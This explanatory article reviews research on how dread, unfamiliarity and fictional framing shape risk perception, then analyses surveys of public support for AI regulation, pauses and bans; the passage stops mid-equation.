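# How dread and fictional framing shape public support for AI safety policies

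## What dread, unknown risk, amplification and framing mean

Public opinion about AI safety policy concerns what governments should do to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Mandatory safety standards would require tests and safeguards for advanced AI while allowing development to continue. A pause would halt the building of more powerful AI until developers or governments meet a stated condition. A ban would prohibit building or using a whole class of systems, such as weapons that choose their own targets. Hardly anyone has first-hand experience of the gravest dangers these measures address, so people judge those dangers by how dreadful and strange they seem and by the images that come to mind, many of them from science fiction.

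Psychologists have studied dread and strangeness since the 1970s under the name of risk perception. Communication researchers study how stories, images and wording influence people. Both fields developed by studying subjects other than AI, such as nuclear reactors, pesticides and television, and their main terms are easiest to understand through those examples.

### Nuclear power and home appliances

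In the 1970s nuclear power killed an estimated 100 or so Americans a year (estimates ran from 16 to 600) and home appliances about 200, according to figures reproduced in a set of classroom materials, *Lesson 2 Background Notes*. Yet when members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk, they put nuclear power first and home appliances 29th. A group of experts put them 20th and 22nd, according to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*.

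The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list, even though they underestimated how many people it killed. On average, they guessed that it caused 20 deaths a year, compared with 200 from appliances.

People saw nuclear power as risky partly because of how many deaths they expected in a disastrous year. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) also asked people how much worse such a year would be than an average one. Almost 40 percent of the answers implied more than 10,000 nuclear deaths, and over a quarter implied 100,000 or more. The US government's reactor study had estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident. But disaster potential mattered little for most of the other items on the list, so it could not fully explain perceived risk.

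### The psychometric paradigm

The psychometric paradigm is a research method in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers then identify the few dimensions behind the ratings. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two co-authors introduced it in 1978 to ask people directly about acceptable risk, which the engineer Chauncey Starr had tried to infer from economic and accident data. Starr had concluded that people tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards with the same benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans in 2013 and described the procedure in detail in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

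Some participants first judge the risks of the thirty items, while others judge the benefits. Those judging risk give the least risky item a score of 10 and score the rest in proportion, so 200 means twenty times as risky. Everyone then says how many times safer each item would have to become, or how much riskier it could become, for its risk to be acceptable. According to the instructions, an unacceptable risk calls for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice", so this measure already touches on policy. Finally, participants use nine seven-point scales to rate whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, whether those exposed know the risk, whether scientists know it, whether people can avert it through personal skill, whether it is new, whether it kills one at a time or many at once, whether people can think about it calmly or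 dread it "on the level of a gut reaction", and whether a mishap is likely to be fatal.

The researchers average each rating over all participants, which leaves a table of thirty hazards by nine scales. They correlate every pair of scales across the thirty hazards. Many pairs move together: a risk that people call involuntary they also tend to call uncontrollable. Factor analysis then looks for a small number of underlying scores that would reproduce those correlations. With two factors, the standardised rating z of hazard i on scale j is approximately

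z(i, j) ≈ a(j, 1) × F(i, 1) + a(j, 2) × F(i, 2)

F(i, 1) and F(i, 2) are the hazard's positions on the two factors. The loadings, a, measure how closely a scale follows each factor. The squares of a scale's two loadings add up to the share of its variation that the factors account for. For involuntariness in 1978, that is 0.89² + 0.03², or about 79 percent. Across all nine scales, the two factors accounted for 80 percent of the variation in 1978 and 84 percent in 2013.

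The loadings below come from Fox-Glassman and Weber, with some signs reversed so that a positive number always points towards the label.

| Scale | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
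| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The 1978 results only partly match the usual split between dread risk and unknown risk. The feeling of dread loaded slightly more on what people now call the unknown factor, and the "dread" factor was mostly about fatality (the 1978 paper called it "severity"). The usual division came from later studies, including Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), and the 2013 data fit it better than the 1978 data do. Dread risk is the degree to which a hazard feels uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on people against their will. Unknown risk is the degree to which it seems new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science.

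Researchers can plot hazards on a map by their scores for dread and unknown risk. Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology score high on both. Nerve gas and large dams are dreaded but well understood. Microwave ovens and water chlorination were, at the time, poorly understood but not dreaded. Bicycles and power mowers were neither dreaded nor poorly understood. AI was not on the early lists of hazards.

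Slovic and colleagues' most important finding for policy was that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier laypeople judge it, the more they want its risk reduced, and the more they want strict regulation used to reduce it. Experts' judgements followed expected yearly deaths and had little to do with a hazard's position on the map of dread and unknown risk.

### How far the dread finding reaches

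That finding compares hazards with one another. It shows that the public wants stricter rules for nuclear power than for bicycles, but not that the people who dread nuclear power most want the strictest rules for it. Most questions about AI opinion are of this second kind, comparing different people's views of one technology.

Slovic and colleagues went back to the individual answers of 95 laypeople to check whether the correlations between hazards also held between people. Across the averages for thirty hazards, dread correlated 0.68 with perceived risk. When they compared people's answers about one hazard at a time, the mean correlation was 0.19 (0.24 for nuclear power). The correlation between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it fell less, from 0.81 to 0.43. Some of the drop is noise, since averaging cancels out careless answers and differences in how people use rating scales. Slovic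 and colleagues also cite a survey of 367 people, from Sierra Club members to nuclear engineers, which found many of the usual relationships between individuals. Correlations are easier to find in a sample like this, where people disagree more.

Later work mostly confirmed the worry. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, objected that the early studies seemed to treat dread as a property of the hazard when it may vary with the person. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, used data from Santiago, Chile, and found that the dimensions explained less once the researchers stopped averaging. The dimensions explained less again, by about the same amount, when the researchers compared people rather than hazards.

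None of this shows that dread causes the demand for rules. People who already oppose nuclear power have a reason to call it dreadful, and distrust of the industry could lead people both to call it dreadful and to want rules. When Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine characteristics into one model, dread and fatality no longer independently predicted perceived risk. The correlation between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it, which had been strong in 1978 (0.66 and 0.75), was weak and statistically insignificant in their study (0.19 and 0.25). Their participants rated handguns the riskiest item but, on average, wanted that risk left about where it was. I would be cautious about this last result, because the same small sample wanted skiing made some seven to twelve times safer, which suggests that a few extreme answers skewed the averages. Still, it suggests that a high risk rating doesn't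 necessarily mean people want action.

In the 2013 data, by contrast, hazards that scored higher on unknown risk got slightly lower risk ratings. Unknown risk does seem to matter in how people interpret an accident. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students how far an accident with one or two deaths would serve as a warning that similar or worse ones might follow. This "signal potential" correlated 0.58 with a hazard's dread score, 0.71 with its unknown score and 0.92 with the two combined. In a smaller study, 21 women judged ten invented accidents. The number of deaths predicted how much grief they saw in each accident, but not how worried they would be or how much effort they thought prevention deserved. A partial reactor meltdown that kills one person may reveal a great deal about reactors, whereas people learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice and kills 27.

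### Social amplification and Three Mile Island

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) extended the idea of accidents as signals to explain why hazards that experts consider minor can produce enormous public reactions. Social amplification of risk is the process by which experts, media, groups and institutions strengthen or weaken public reaction to a hazard. It begins with an event, or a report of one, that produces signals. These pass through "stations" such as scientists, government agencies, news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders and circles of friends. Each station drops some of what it receives, interprets the rest, attaches values to it and passes on a new message. Reactions tend to be stronger when there is a lot of information, when experts disagree openly, when the presentation is dramatic, and when symbols call up other fears. People's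 responses then affect sales, property values, regulation, insurance and trust, and these secondary effects can start another round of amplification.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is the standard example of amplification. It caused no immediate deaths, and analysts expected few if any later cancers. But media coverage was massive, and during the accident it included warnings that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and release radioactive material. People also associated nuclear power with nuclear weapons. Because nuclear power ranked high on both dread and unknown risk, many people took the accident as evidence that nobody properly understood or controlled the technology.

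The secondary effects were much larger than the direct damage. Kasperson and colleagues list the ruin of the utility that owned the plant, stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide, stronger public opposition to nuclear power and possibly greater concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. Strong public concern also led operators around the world to shut down and restart their reactors more often for safety checks. This may have raised the risk, because shutting down and restarting are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

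The same process can also weaken reactions. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all well-documented causes of death that drew little public alarm at the time. The framework is so broad that it can fit almost any outcome once it is known, because a strong reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation. Its inventors offered it as a "fledgling conceptual framework" rather than a predictive theory. In practice its baseline for judging reactions is expert assessment, which is a problem for AI because the experts disagree. People also drew different lessons from Three Mile Island. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) observed in *Facts vs. Fears* that for some it proved a catastrophic meltdown was possible. Others saw it as confirmation that the safety systems worked.

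### Four ways a story or a phrase might change opinion

Much of the work on media and risk draws on a mental shortcut that psychologists call availability, in which people judge an event likely if they can easily recall or imagine it. Slovic and colleagues concluded that merely discussing a remote hazard can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. They suggested that vivid films such as *Jaws* and *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about a nuclear reactor, could seriously distort judgements of risk, but they used the films as examples and did not test their effects. Fiction might affect opinion about AI in at least four ways, which lead to different predictions.

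Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out over others. The chance of dying on a single car trip is about 1 in 3.5 million, which makes a seat belt seem like a nuisance, but over fifty years of driving the chance is about 1 in 100. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figure viewed seat belts more favourably than people who considered a single trip. Fictional framing describes a real risk through the words, images or plots of science fiction. If this framing has an effect, people who read about a "killer robot" should answer differently from people who read about the same machine under a technical name. The theory does not predict the direction of the difference, since the phrase could make the danger vivid or make it sound like make-believe.

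Priming means bringing a subject to mind before asking a question, without changing how the question describes the issue. A survey might ask about *The Terminator* before asking about a pause on AI development. If priming works, the order of the questions will change the answers, probably for a short time. But if people already think of the film whenever they hear "AI", reminding them of it adds nothing, and the experiment will find no effect even though fiction has shaped every answer.

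Cultivation is the slow effect of long exposure to media. If it occurs, people who have spent years with stories of machine revolt will hold beliefs closer to those stories, even if no single film moves anyone much. The evidence for such effects is usually correlational, which makes the direction of influence hard to establish. In an older study, two US newspapers carried about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Readers' estimates of how often each cause of death occurs correlated with the coverage at about 0.70, and more strongly after allowing for the true frequencies. But as Slovic and colleagues pointed out, newspapers may also print what people already think important. Similarly, people who already fear AI may seek out films about it.

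Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. The theory predicts that the most absorbed viewers will move furthest towards the beliefs the story implies, and that knowing the story is invented will only partly reduce this effect. This is a reason to study plots as well as fear, because a film could convince viewers that the answer is to destroy the machine while teaching them little about safety testing.

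### Concern, policy support, salience and willingness to act

Any of these influences could change one of four kinds of opinion without changing the others. Concern is how worried people are about AI. Policy support is whether they favour a named measure when asked. Salience is how highly they rank the issue among the issues they care about. Willingness to act is whether they would give something up for it, such as a vote, money or an evening at a public meeting.

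The risk literature has examples of each varying separately from the others. In the 2013 handgun ratings, people perceived a high risk but had little wish to reduce it. Concern can also depend on the form of the question. When researchers asked people for the death rate from influenza, the answers averaged 393 per 100,000 cases. When they gave people the number of cases and asked for the number of deaths, the answers implied a rate of 6 per 100,000.

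Salience is the easiest to overlook, because asking people about a concern draws some of their attention to it. People express concern for future generations when they rate hazards on a scale for "threat to future generations". But Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which respondents raised their own worries about industrial facilities, and nobody mentioned future generations. Many people could sincerely support a measure against human extinction in a survey and still not consider it when they vote.

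Action is harder to produce than any of these, and harder to sustain. The seat-belt researchers left open whether their participants' improved attitudes would last or lead them to wear seat belts. Purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake, then fall steadily as memories fade.

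## How people rate AI on dread and unfamiliarity

Few studies have asked people to rate AI and other hazards on both dread and unknown risk, which is necessary to place AI on the map of the two. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 Italian workers to rate generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or video) and six other digital hazards. The workers rated it in the middle on dread and far above the others on unknown risk. Larger surveys cover many more uses of AI, but they measure only how risky people think each one is.

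### Generative AI among seven digital hazards

Carbone and colleagues recruited participants online in April 2025. All used digital tools at work, and about half worked in IT. They first rated each hazard's overall risk from 1 to 7, then rated it on nine more seven-point scales, much like those of the 1978 study. Five of these scales made up the dread score. The other four made up the unknown score and covered how delayed the harm is, how new the risk is, and how well workers and experts understand it.

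| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and PINs | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

AI has the highest "unknown" score of any hazard, by almost a full point. Its dread score is only the fourth highest, and its overall risk rating is the second lowest. Participants disagreed more about AI's overall risk than about any other hazard's.

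Carbone and colleagues describe generative AI as high on both dread and unknown risk, as nuclear reactors were on the early maps. I would not read much into the resemblance, because the dread score is 4.39 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, and the list contained nothing like a reactor or a nerve gas for comparison. The descriptions that participants read also differed in tone. The phishing description mentioned cybercriminals who trick people and demand a ransom, while the AI description mentioned only a technology that creates original content. The results therefore concern chatbots and image generators. People might rate autonomous weapons or a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, very differently.

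Individual participants who dreaded generative AI more also tended to rate it riskier. The correlation was 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards. Participants also found AI unfamiliar, but those who found it more unfamiliar did not tend to rate it riskier, as its unknown score had almost no correlation with its overall risk (−0.05).

Carbone and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their ratings, and all four gave AI the highest unknown score, including the group with the most cybersecurity expertise. That group, 78 percent of whom were IT workers, gave AI 4.07 and no other hazard more than 2.93. The groups overlap too much to be treated as distinct types of people, despite labels such as "Vigilant Realists". An IT company that employs one of the authors funded the study but, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis.

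### A German survey of 71 predictions

For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. They surveyed 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population. Each person rated 15 statements picked at random, so each statement received about 230 sets of ratings. People judged whether what the statement described would happen, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall. They made each judgement with a single mark on a six-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100.

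The average statement scored +35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for overall value. People saw the most risk in criminals misusing AI (+68), AI supervising private life (+67) and AI determining warfare (+66). They saw the least in AI being humorous (−23). Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that the averages depend heavily on which statements they chose, so the averages do not show how people rate AI in general.

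The researchers then used regression to find out how far perceived risk and perceived benefit each predicted a statement's overall value. According to the abstract, the coefficients were −0.504 for risk and +0.710 for benefit. With a constant worked out from the published averages, the equation is

value ≈ 1.5 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

If people rate two statements as equally useful but one as 10 points riskier, the equation predicts that the riskier one's value will be about 5 points lower. If they rate the two as equally risky but one as 10 points more useful, it predicts that the more useful one's value will be about 7 points higher. People gave similar risk ratings to AI destroying humanity (42) and AI driving cars (36), but they rated the first as useless (−29) and the second as useful (+22). The equation therefore predicts values of −41 and −1, and the actual values were −43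 and +4.

The same paper's results section and its journal version, *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), give slightly different coefficients of −0.490 for risk and +0.672 for benefit. Their model includes an extra term for the combination of risk and benefit, which did not matter. In both versions, benefit has a stronger association with people's ratings than risk does.

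Risk and benefit together explained about 96 percent of the variation in average value ratings across 71 statements. Averaging removes most individual disagreement, so the figure does not mean that one person's opinions can be predicted this accurately. The scales also overlap, since "useful" and "positive" are close in meaning and someone with a vaguely bad feeling about a statement can express it on every scale. The researchers had also asked about risk to society, but dropped the question because the answers correlated 0.93 with those about personal risk. They describe the ratings as quick, heuristic judgements.

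Expected likelihood, by contrast, was only weakly related to how valuable or risky people considered a development. Its correlation across statements was 0.05 with value and 0.15 with risk, and neither was statistically significant.

This makes the rating for human extinction hard to interpret. AI destroying humanity scored 42 for personal risk, well below AI making decisions on hiring and firing (58). People thought it even less likely that AI would administer justice, yet they gave that a risk score of 65, so the low score for extinction is probably not explained by how unlikely it seemed. Perhaps some people took the extinction statement for science fiction and didn't answer it seriously, or were answering too fast to think about what it meant. Brauner and colleagues did not ask people for their reasons.

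The survey's only question on governance was what AI governance should mainly focus on. Human control and supervision came first with 45 percent, followed by transparency with 13 percent. The answers indicate what people would prioritise, but not whether they would back any particular law.

### Experts, the public and two countries

A companion study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared the same 1,100 Germans with 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany. The journal version is *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). A third study, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), used the 71 statements to survey 52 people from Germany and 60 from China, whom the researchers reached through their own social networks. The table shows each group's average ratings.

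| Group | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German public | 12.7 | 34.7 | −5.2 | −19.7 |
| AI researchers | 25.2 | 19.3 | 15.3 | −4.0 |
| Small German sample | 22.2 | 18.4 | 7.1 | −11.9 |
| Small Chinese sample | 11.9 | 3.5 | 21.5 | 19.7 |

The AI researchers saw less risk than the public, and the risk they saw had less effect on their overall judgement. In this regression, which compares people instead of statements, the public's coefficients were −0.361 for risk and +0.703 for benefit, so benefit counted about twice as much as risk. The researchers' were −0.195 and +0.623, so benefit counted about three times as much. Judging by the standard errors, the two groups probably do differ in how much weight they give risk, but the difference for benefit could easily be chance. Researchers may give risk less weight because they know more about AI, but it may also be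 that people who worry about AI are less inclined to choose a career in it.

The two groups differed most over the scenarios familiar from films. The public leaned towards thinking that humans would lose control of AI within ten years (+18), and the researchers leaned against it (−24). The public rated AI destroying humanity as unlikely (−20), and the researchers rated it as much less likely still (−76, close to the bottom of the scale). But the researchers thought extinction would be worse if it happened (−81, compared with the public's −43). (The paper's text describes the public as more negative about such outcomes, but its table of ratings shows the opposite.) The researchers also saw more risk than the public in AI dividing society and in AI knowing everything about them. Each statement received only about 25 ratings from researchers, so small differences on single statements mean little.

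The comparison between Germany and China is much weaker. Chinese participants saw less risk and more benefit, and they seemed to weigh the two about equally, with coefficients of −0.463 for risk and +0.484 for benefit, compared with −0.337 and +0.715 for the Germans. Brauner and colleagues conclude that the two groups trade off risk and benefit differently, but the standard errors don't really support this. The gap between the risk coefficients is about as large as its standard error, and the gap between the benefit coefficients is less than twice its standard error. The regression does support the conclusion that Chinese participants valued AI more highly at any given level of risk and benefit.

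Even that may have more to do with who took part than with nationality. Both samples were young and highly educated, and a Chinese graduate student had shared the survey with friends, colleagues and family. Only about a dozen people in each country rated any one statement. On average, the small German sample rated risk 16 points lower than the representative German sample did, a bigger gap than the 15 points between the small German and Chinese samples. A study of more than 10,000 people in 20 countries does point in the same direction. According to the Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*, people in China reported relatively little fear of AI taking over jobs such as doctor or judge, while people in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States reported more.

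### What a general risk rating leaves out

Brauner and colleagues cite Slovic's work in all three of their studies and describe them as applications of the psychometric paradigm. They use the paradigm's rating scales but never ask whether AI is uncontrollable, catastrophic, new or poorly understood, and they leave out the breakdown into dread and unknown risk.

Many other studies also leave out dread and unfamiliarity. Gabbiadini and co-authors (2024) found that people perceive AI along two opposed dimensions, social risk and social value. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, and the main factors they compared included perceived benefits and concerns. Such measures are reasonable for studying whether people will accept a technology, but they cannot show where AI falls on a risk map of dread and unfamiliarity.

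In the German survey, AI supervising private life and AI determining warfare got almost the same risk rating. They would probably be far apart on a dread scale, because war kills many people at once and surveillance usually kills nobody. A single risk rating doesn't capture this difference. We also can't tell from it whether people want an AI system controlled because it could cause a disaster, because they never agreed to it, or because they expect it to cause small harms every day. Those reasons might lead them to want different rules.

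The coefficient of −0.504 relates general risk to whether people saw a development as positive or negative, so it isn't evidence that dread drives support for AI regulation. The Italian study did measure dread, but its outcomes were overall risk and people's own online security habits, so it isn't evidence about regulation either. Neither study can test whether the link that Slovic and colleagues found between dread and strict regulation also holds for AI. That would take a survey in which people rate several kinds of AI, along with familiar hazards such as nuclear power and cars, on all the dread and unknown scales and then say which rules they want for each.

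### Will AI become familiar?

If unknown risk reflects unfamiliarity, AI's score should fall as more people use it, though use should not affect every judgement in the score equally. Someone who works with a chatbot every day will stop thinking of it as new and may feel that workers understand its risks. But daily use gives them no reason to think that experts understand those risks or that any harm will appear quickly.

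AI still had by far the highest unknown score in the Italian survey, which took place more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, among people who used digital tools at work. The score may already have been falling from a higher level, but this was a single survey, and researchers would have to repeat the same scales over several years to find a trend. Carbone and colleagues also did not report how often participants used AI, which would have allowed them to compare heavy users with people who had never tried it.

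The evidence on knowledge and perceived risk is mixed. In the German survey, people who felt better prepared to use AI saw slightly less risk in it (a correlation of −0.175) and more benefit (0.274). But Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. Unfamiliarity was unrelated to perceived risk among the Italian workers, so AI could become an everyday tool without seeming any safer. Familiarity might still affect how people interpret an accident.

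AI also keeps changing in a way that microwave ovens did not. People may get used to writing assistants while developers release systems that act on their own for days, and a survey that asks about "AI" will mix the two. People could come to rate chatbots as more familiar while their ratings of loss of control over advanced AI stay the same, since few will have experienced it.

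## Perceived risk and unpredictability as predictors of the rules people want

Slovic and colleagues found that people want strict regulation for the hazards they dread. Two surveys come close to testing whether the people who see the most danger in AI want the strictest rules for it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to choose between alternative AI rules in December 2025. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. Neither team measured dread. In both surveys, people who saw AI as riskier favoured safety or restrictions more. But perceived risk predicted support for slowing or banning AI much better than it predicted agreement that AI needs regulation.

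### Choosing between two sets of rules

Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which people compare proposals whose features vary at random. One pair looked like this:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The rules would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop them | government authorities | technology firms |
| Level | national | international |

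Participants say which of two proposals they prefer, then rate each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Someone who picks Proposal 1 may want safety, distrust technology firms or prefer national rules, and a single answer can't show which. A computer sets each proposal's features at random, so over many pairs safety proposals come with government rules, or with national ones, as often as innovation proposals do. If people still choose safety proposals more often, their safety purpose must be the reason.

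Each participant judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of that use, written in plain language without science-fiction imagery.

Across the seven countries, the probability that people chose a proposal was approximately

P ≈ 0.409 + 0.125 × safety + 0.029 × government + 0.029 × international

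Each term is 1 if the proposal has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. People therefore chose national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation, the least popular combination, about 41 percent of the time. They chose international safety rules written by governments, the most popular combination, about 59 percent of the time. A safety purpose added about 12 percentage points, roughly four times as much as either international scope or government authorship.

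The 12-point gap understates the preference, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. When the purposes differed, the figures imply that people chose safety about 61 percent of the time, and Americans about 65 percent. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found a more lopsided result with a single direct question. In March 2025, 62 percent of US voters wanted strict rules even if these slowed innovation, and only 20 percent wanted fewer rules. The wording may have contributed, because it paired fewer rules with the phrase "even if it increases AI risk".

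People probably made many of their choices in the conjoint casually. They chose the first proposal 55.8 percent of the time, so coming first helped a proposal almost as much as having a safety purpose did. The features were randomized, so this doesn't bias the results. About 39 percent of participants also failed a demanding attention check, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

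The ratings differed less than the choices might suggest. A safety purpose raised a proposal's rating by only 0.22 points on the seven-point scale, and even the least popular combination averaged about 4.5, above the midpoint. Most people who preferred safety rules evidently didn't object much to rules that promote innovation. Participants couldn't choose a ban, a pause or no rules at all, so the experiment measured what people want regulation to do, assuming there will be some.

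### Differences between countries and uses

The table shows how many points each feature added to the probability that people chose a proposal. Differences marked "ns" are not statistically significant. The first column is the average answer, on a scale of 1 to 7, to a separate question on whether AI requires regulation.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
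|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 (ns) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 (ns) | 1.6 (ns) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 (ns) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (ns) |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries prioritise safety, but in China and India the preference was small and could be chance. (It becomes significant if the researchers leave out the survey weights, which count some participants many times more than others.)

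Chinese participants agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, yet they had the weakest preference for safety and were the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity. They seem to have wanted the government to manage AI's development rather than hold it back. If an international poll measured only whether people think AI needs regulation, China would rank first, and readers could easily mistake that for the greatest caution.

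The preference for safety varied little across the three uses of AI, at 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. If dread were the main reason people want safety rules, the preference would likely be much larger for missiles that operate with little human oversight than for software that replaces call-centre staff. The comparison is only suggestive, since nobody asked participants how much they dreaded each use, and some may have taken "safety" in warfare to mean having the better weapons.

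Views on who should make the rules depended more on what the AI was used for. The preference for international rules was 5.0 points for warfare, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. People preferred governments to firms by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare, but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace.

### Risk, unpredictability and personal harm

Before the experiment, participants rated AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" to human society. Lundgren and Tallberg left out those at the midpoint and found that people who leaned towards risk had a substantially stronger preference for safety over innovation than people who leaned towards opportunity. The preference was also stronger among people who considered AI's consequences unpredictable and, for all three uses, among people who expected AI to affect them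 badly. The researchers had registered all three predictions in advance. Perceived risk was much less related to whether people preferred government or international rules.

The preference for safety was also 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. People with all three are probably overrepresented among those who write the rules.

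Perceived risk explained less about who thinks AI requires regulation at all. With country, age, education, income, trust and several other characteristics held constant, people who leaned towards risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale than people who leaned towards opportunity. High education (0.66), high income (0.62) and being over 65 (0.60) made about as much difference. People at the midpoint of the risk scale scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw AI as an opportunity. Support for regulation was therefore weakest among people with no strong view of AI either way, and enthusiasts often wanted regulation too. As a result, the simple correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was only 0.11.

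Another survey, reported in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), had a similar result. Legal requirements specific to AI were supported by 93.4 percent of people who considered current rules not strict enough and 72.9 percent of those who considered them too strict. Because so many people in both groups agreed, their answers do little to distinguish worried people from hopeful ones.

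### Is unpredictability the same as unknown risk?

The question about unpredictability comes closer to measuring unknown risk than anything in the German surveys. Respondents judged how predictable AI's consequences are "for human society", and someone who thinks scientists understand AI poorly should find its consequences hard to predict. But the question didn't cover whether AI is new or whether its harms are delayed or observable. Something can be old and well studied and still have unpredictable consequences, as economic crises do.

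Respondents may also have taken "unpredictable" to mean that machines do things nobody told them to do, which is closer to being uncontrollable, a part of dread. One question can't separate the two meanings. The overlap might explain why unpredictability had a modest correlation with perceived risk in this survey (0.21), while the unknown score had almost none among the Italian workers.

People who considered AI unpredictable more strongly preferred rules aimed at safety, but they were slightly less likely to agree that AI needs regulation (a correlation of −0.07). Perhaps some of them doubted that rules could control something nobody can foresee. They did tend to trust governments and technology companies less. The correlation is tiny, and because it pools data from seven countries, it may reflect differences between countries more than differences between people.

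### Slowing AI down and banning it

Bullock and colleagues used the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, runs with samples chosen to resemble the American population. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, reported how many people supported each measure in mid-2023:

| Measure | Support |
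|---|---|
| Public campaigns to slow down AI development | 71.3% |
| Government regulation that slows it down | 71.0% |
| A six-month pause on some kinds of development | 69.1% |
| A global ban on developing sentient AI | 69.5% |
| A global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 64.4% |
| A ban on developing artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | 62.9% |

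The question about a pause presented the arguments in favour. When the researchers rewrote it from the critics' point of view, support fell only from 69.1 to 65.9 percent.

Bullock and colleagues combined the answers on campaigns and regulation with a reversed question about opposing such regulation to form a scale for "softer" measures. They combined the three bans into a scale for "stronger" measures. The label "softer" is a little misleading, since the paper defines softer regulation as working without direct enforcement, and government regulation that slows development would presumably need some. Neither scale covers mandatory safety standards, which US voters preferred to every alternative in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

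Perceived risk was the average of four answers: whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, and whether it may harm the respondent personally, people in the US and future generations. The researchers then predicted both policy scales from perceived risk, three kinds of trust, demographics and how often people encounter AI. They estimated the two equations together, because people who support one kind of measure tend to support the other (the correlation was 0.64). Leaving out demographics and exposure to AI, the results were

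slowing ≈ 0.49 × risk + 0.16 × government − 0.14 × companies − 0.18 × AI

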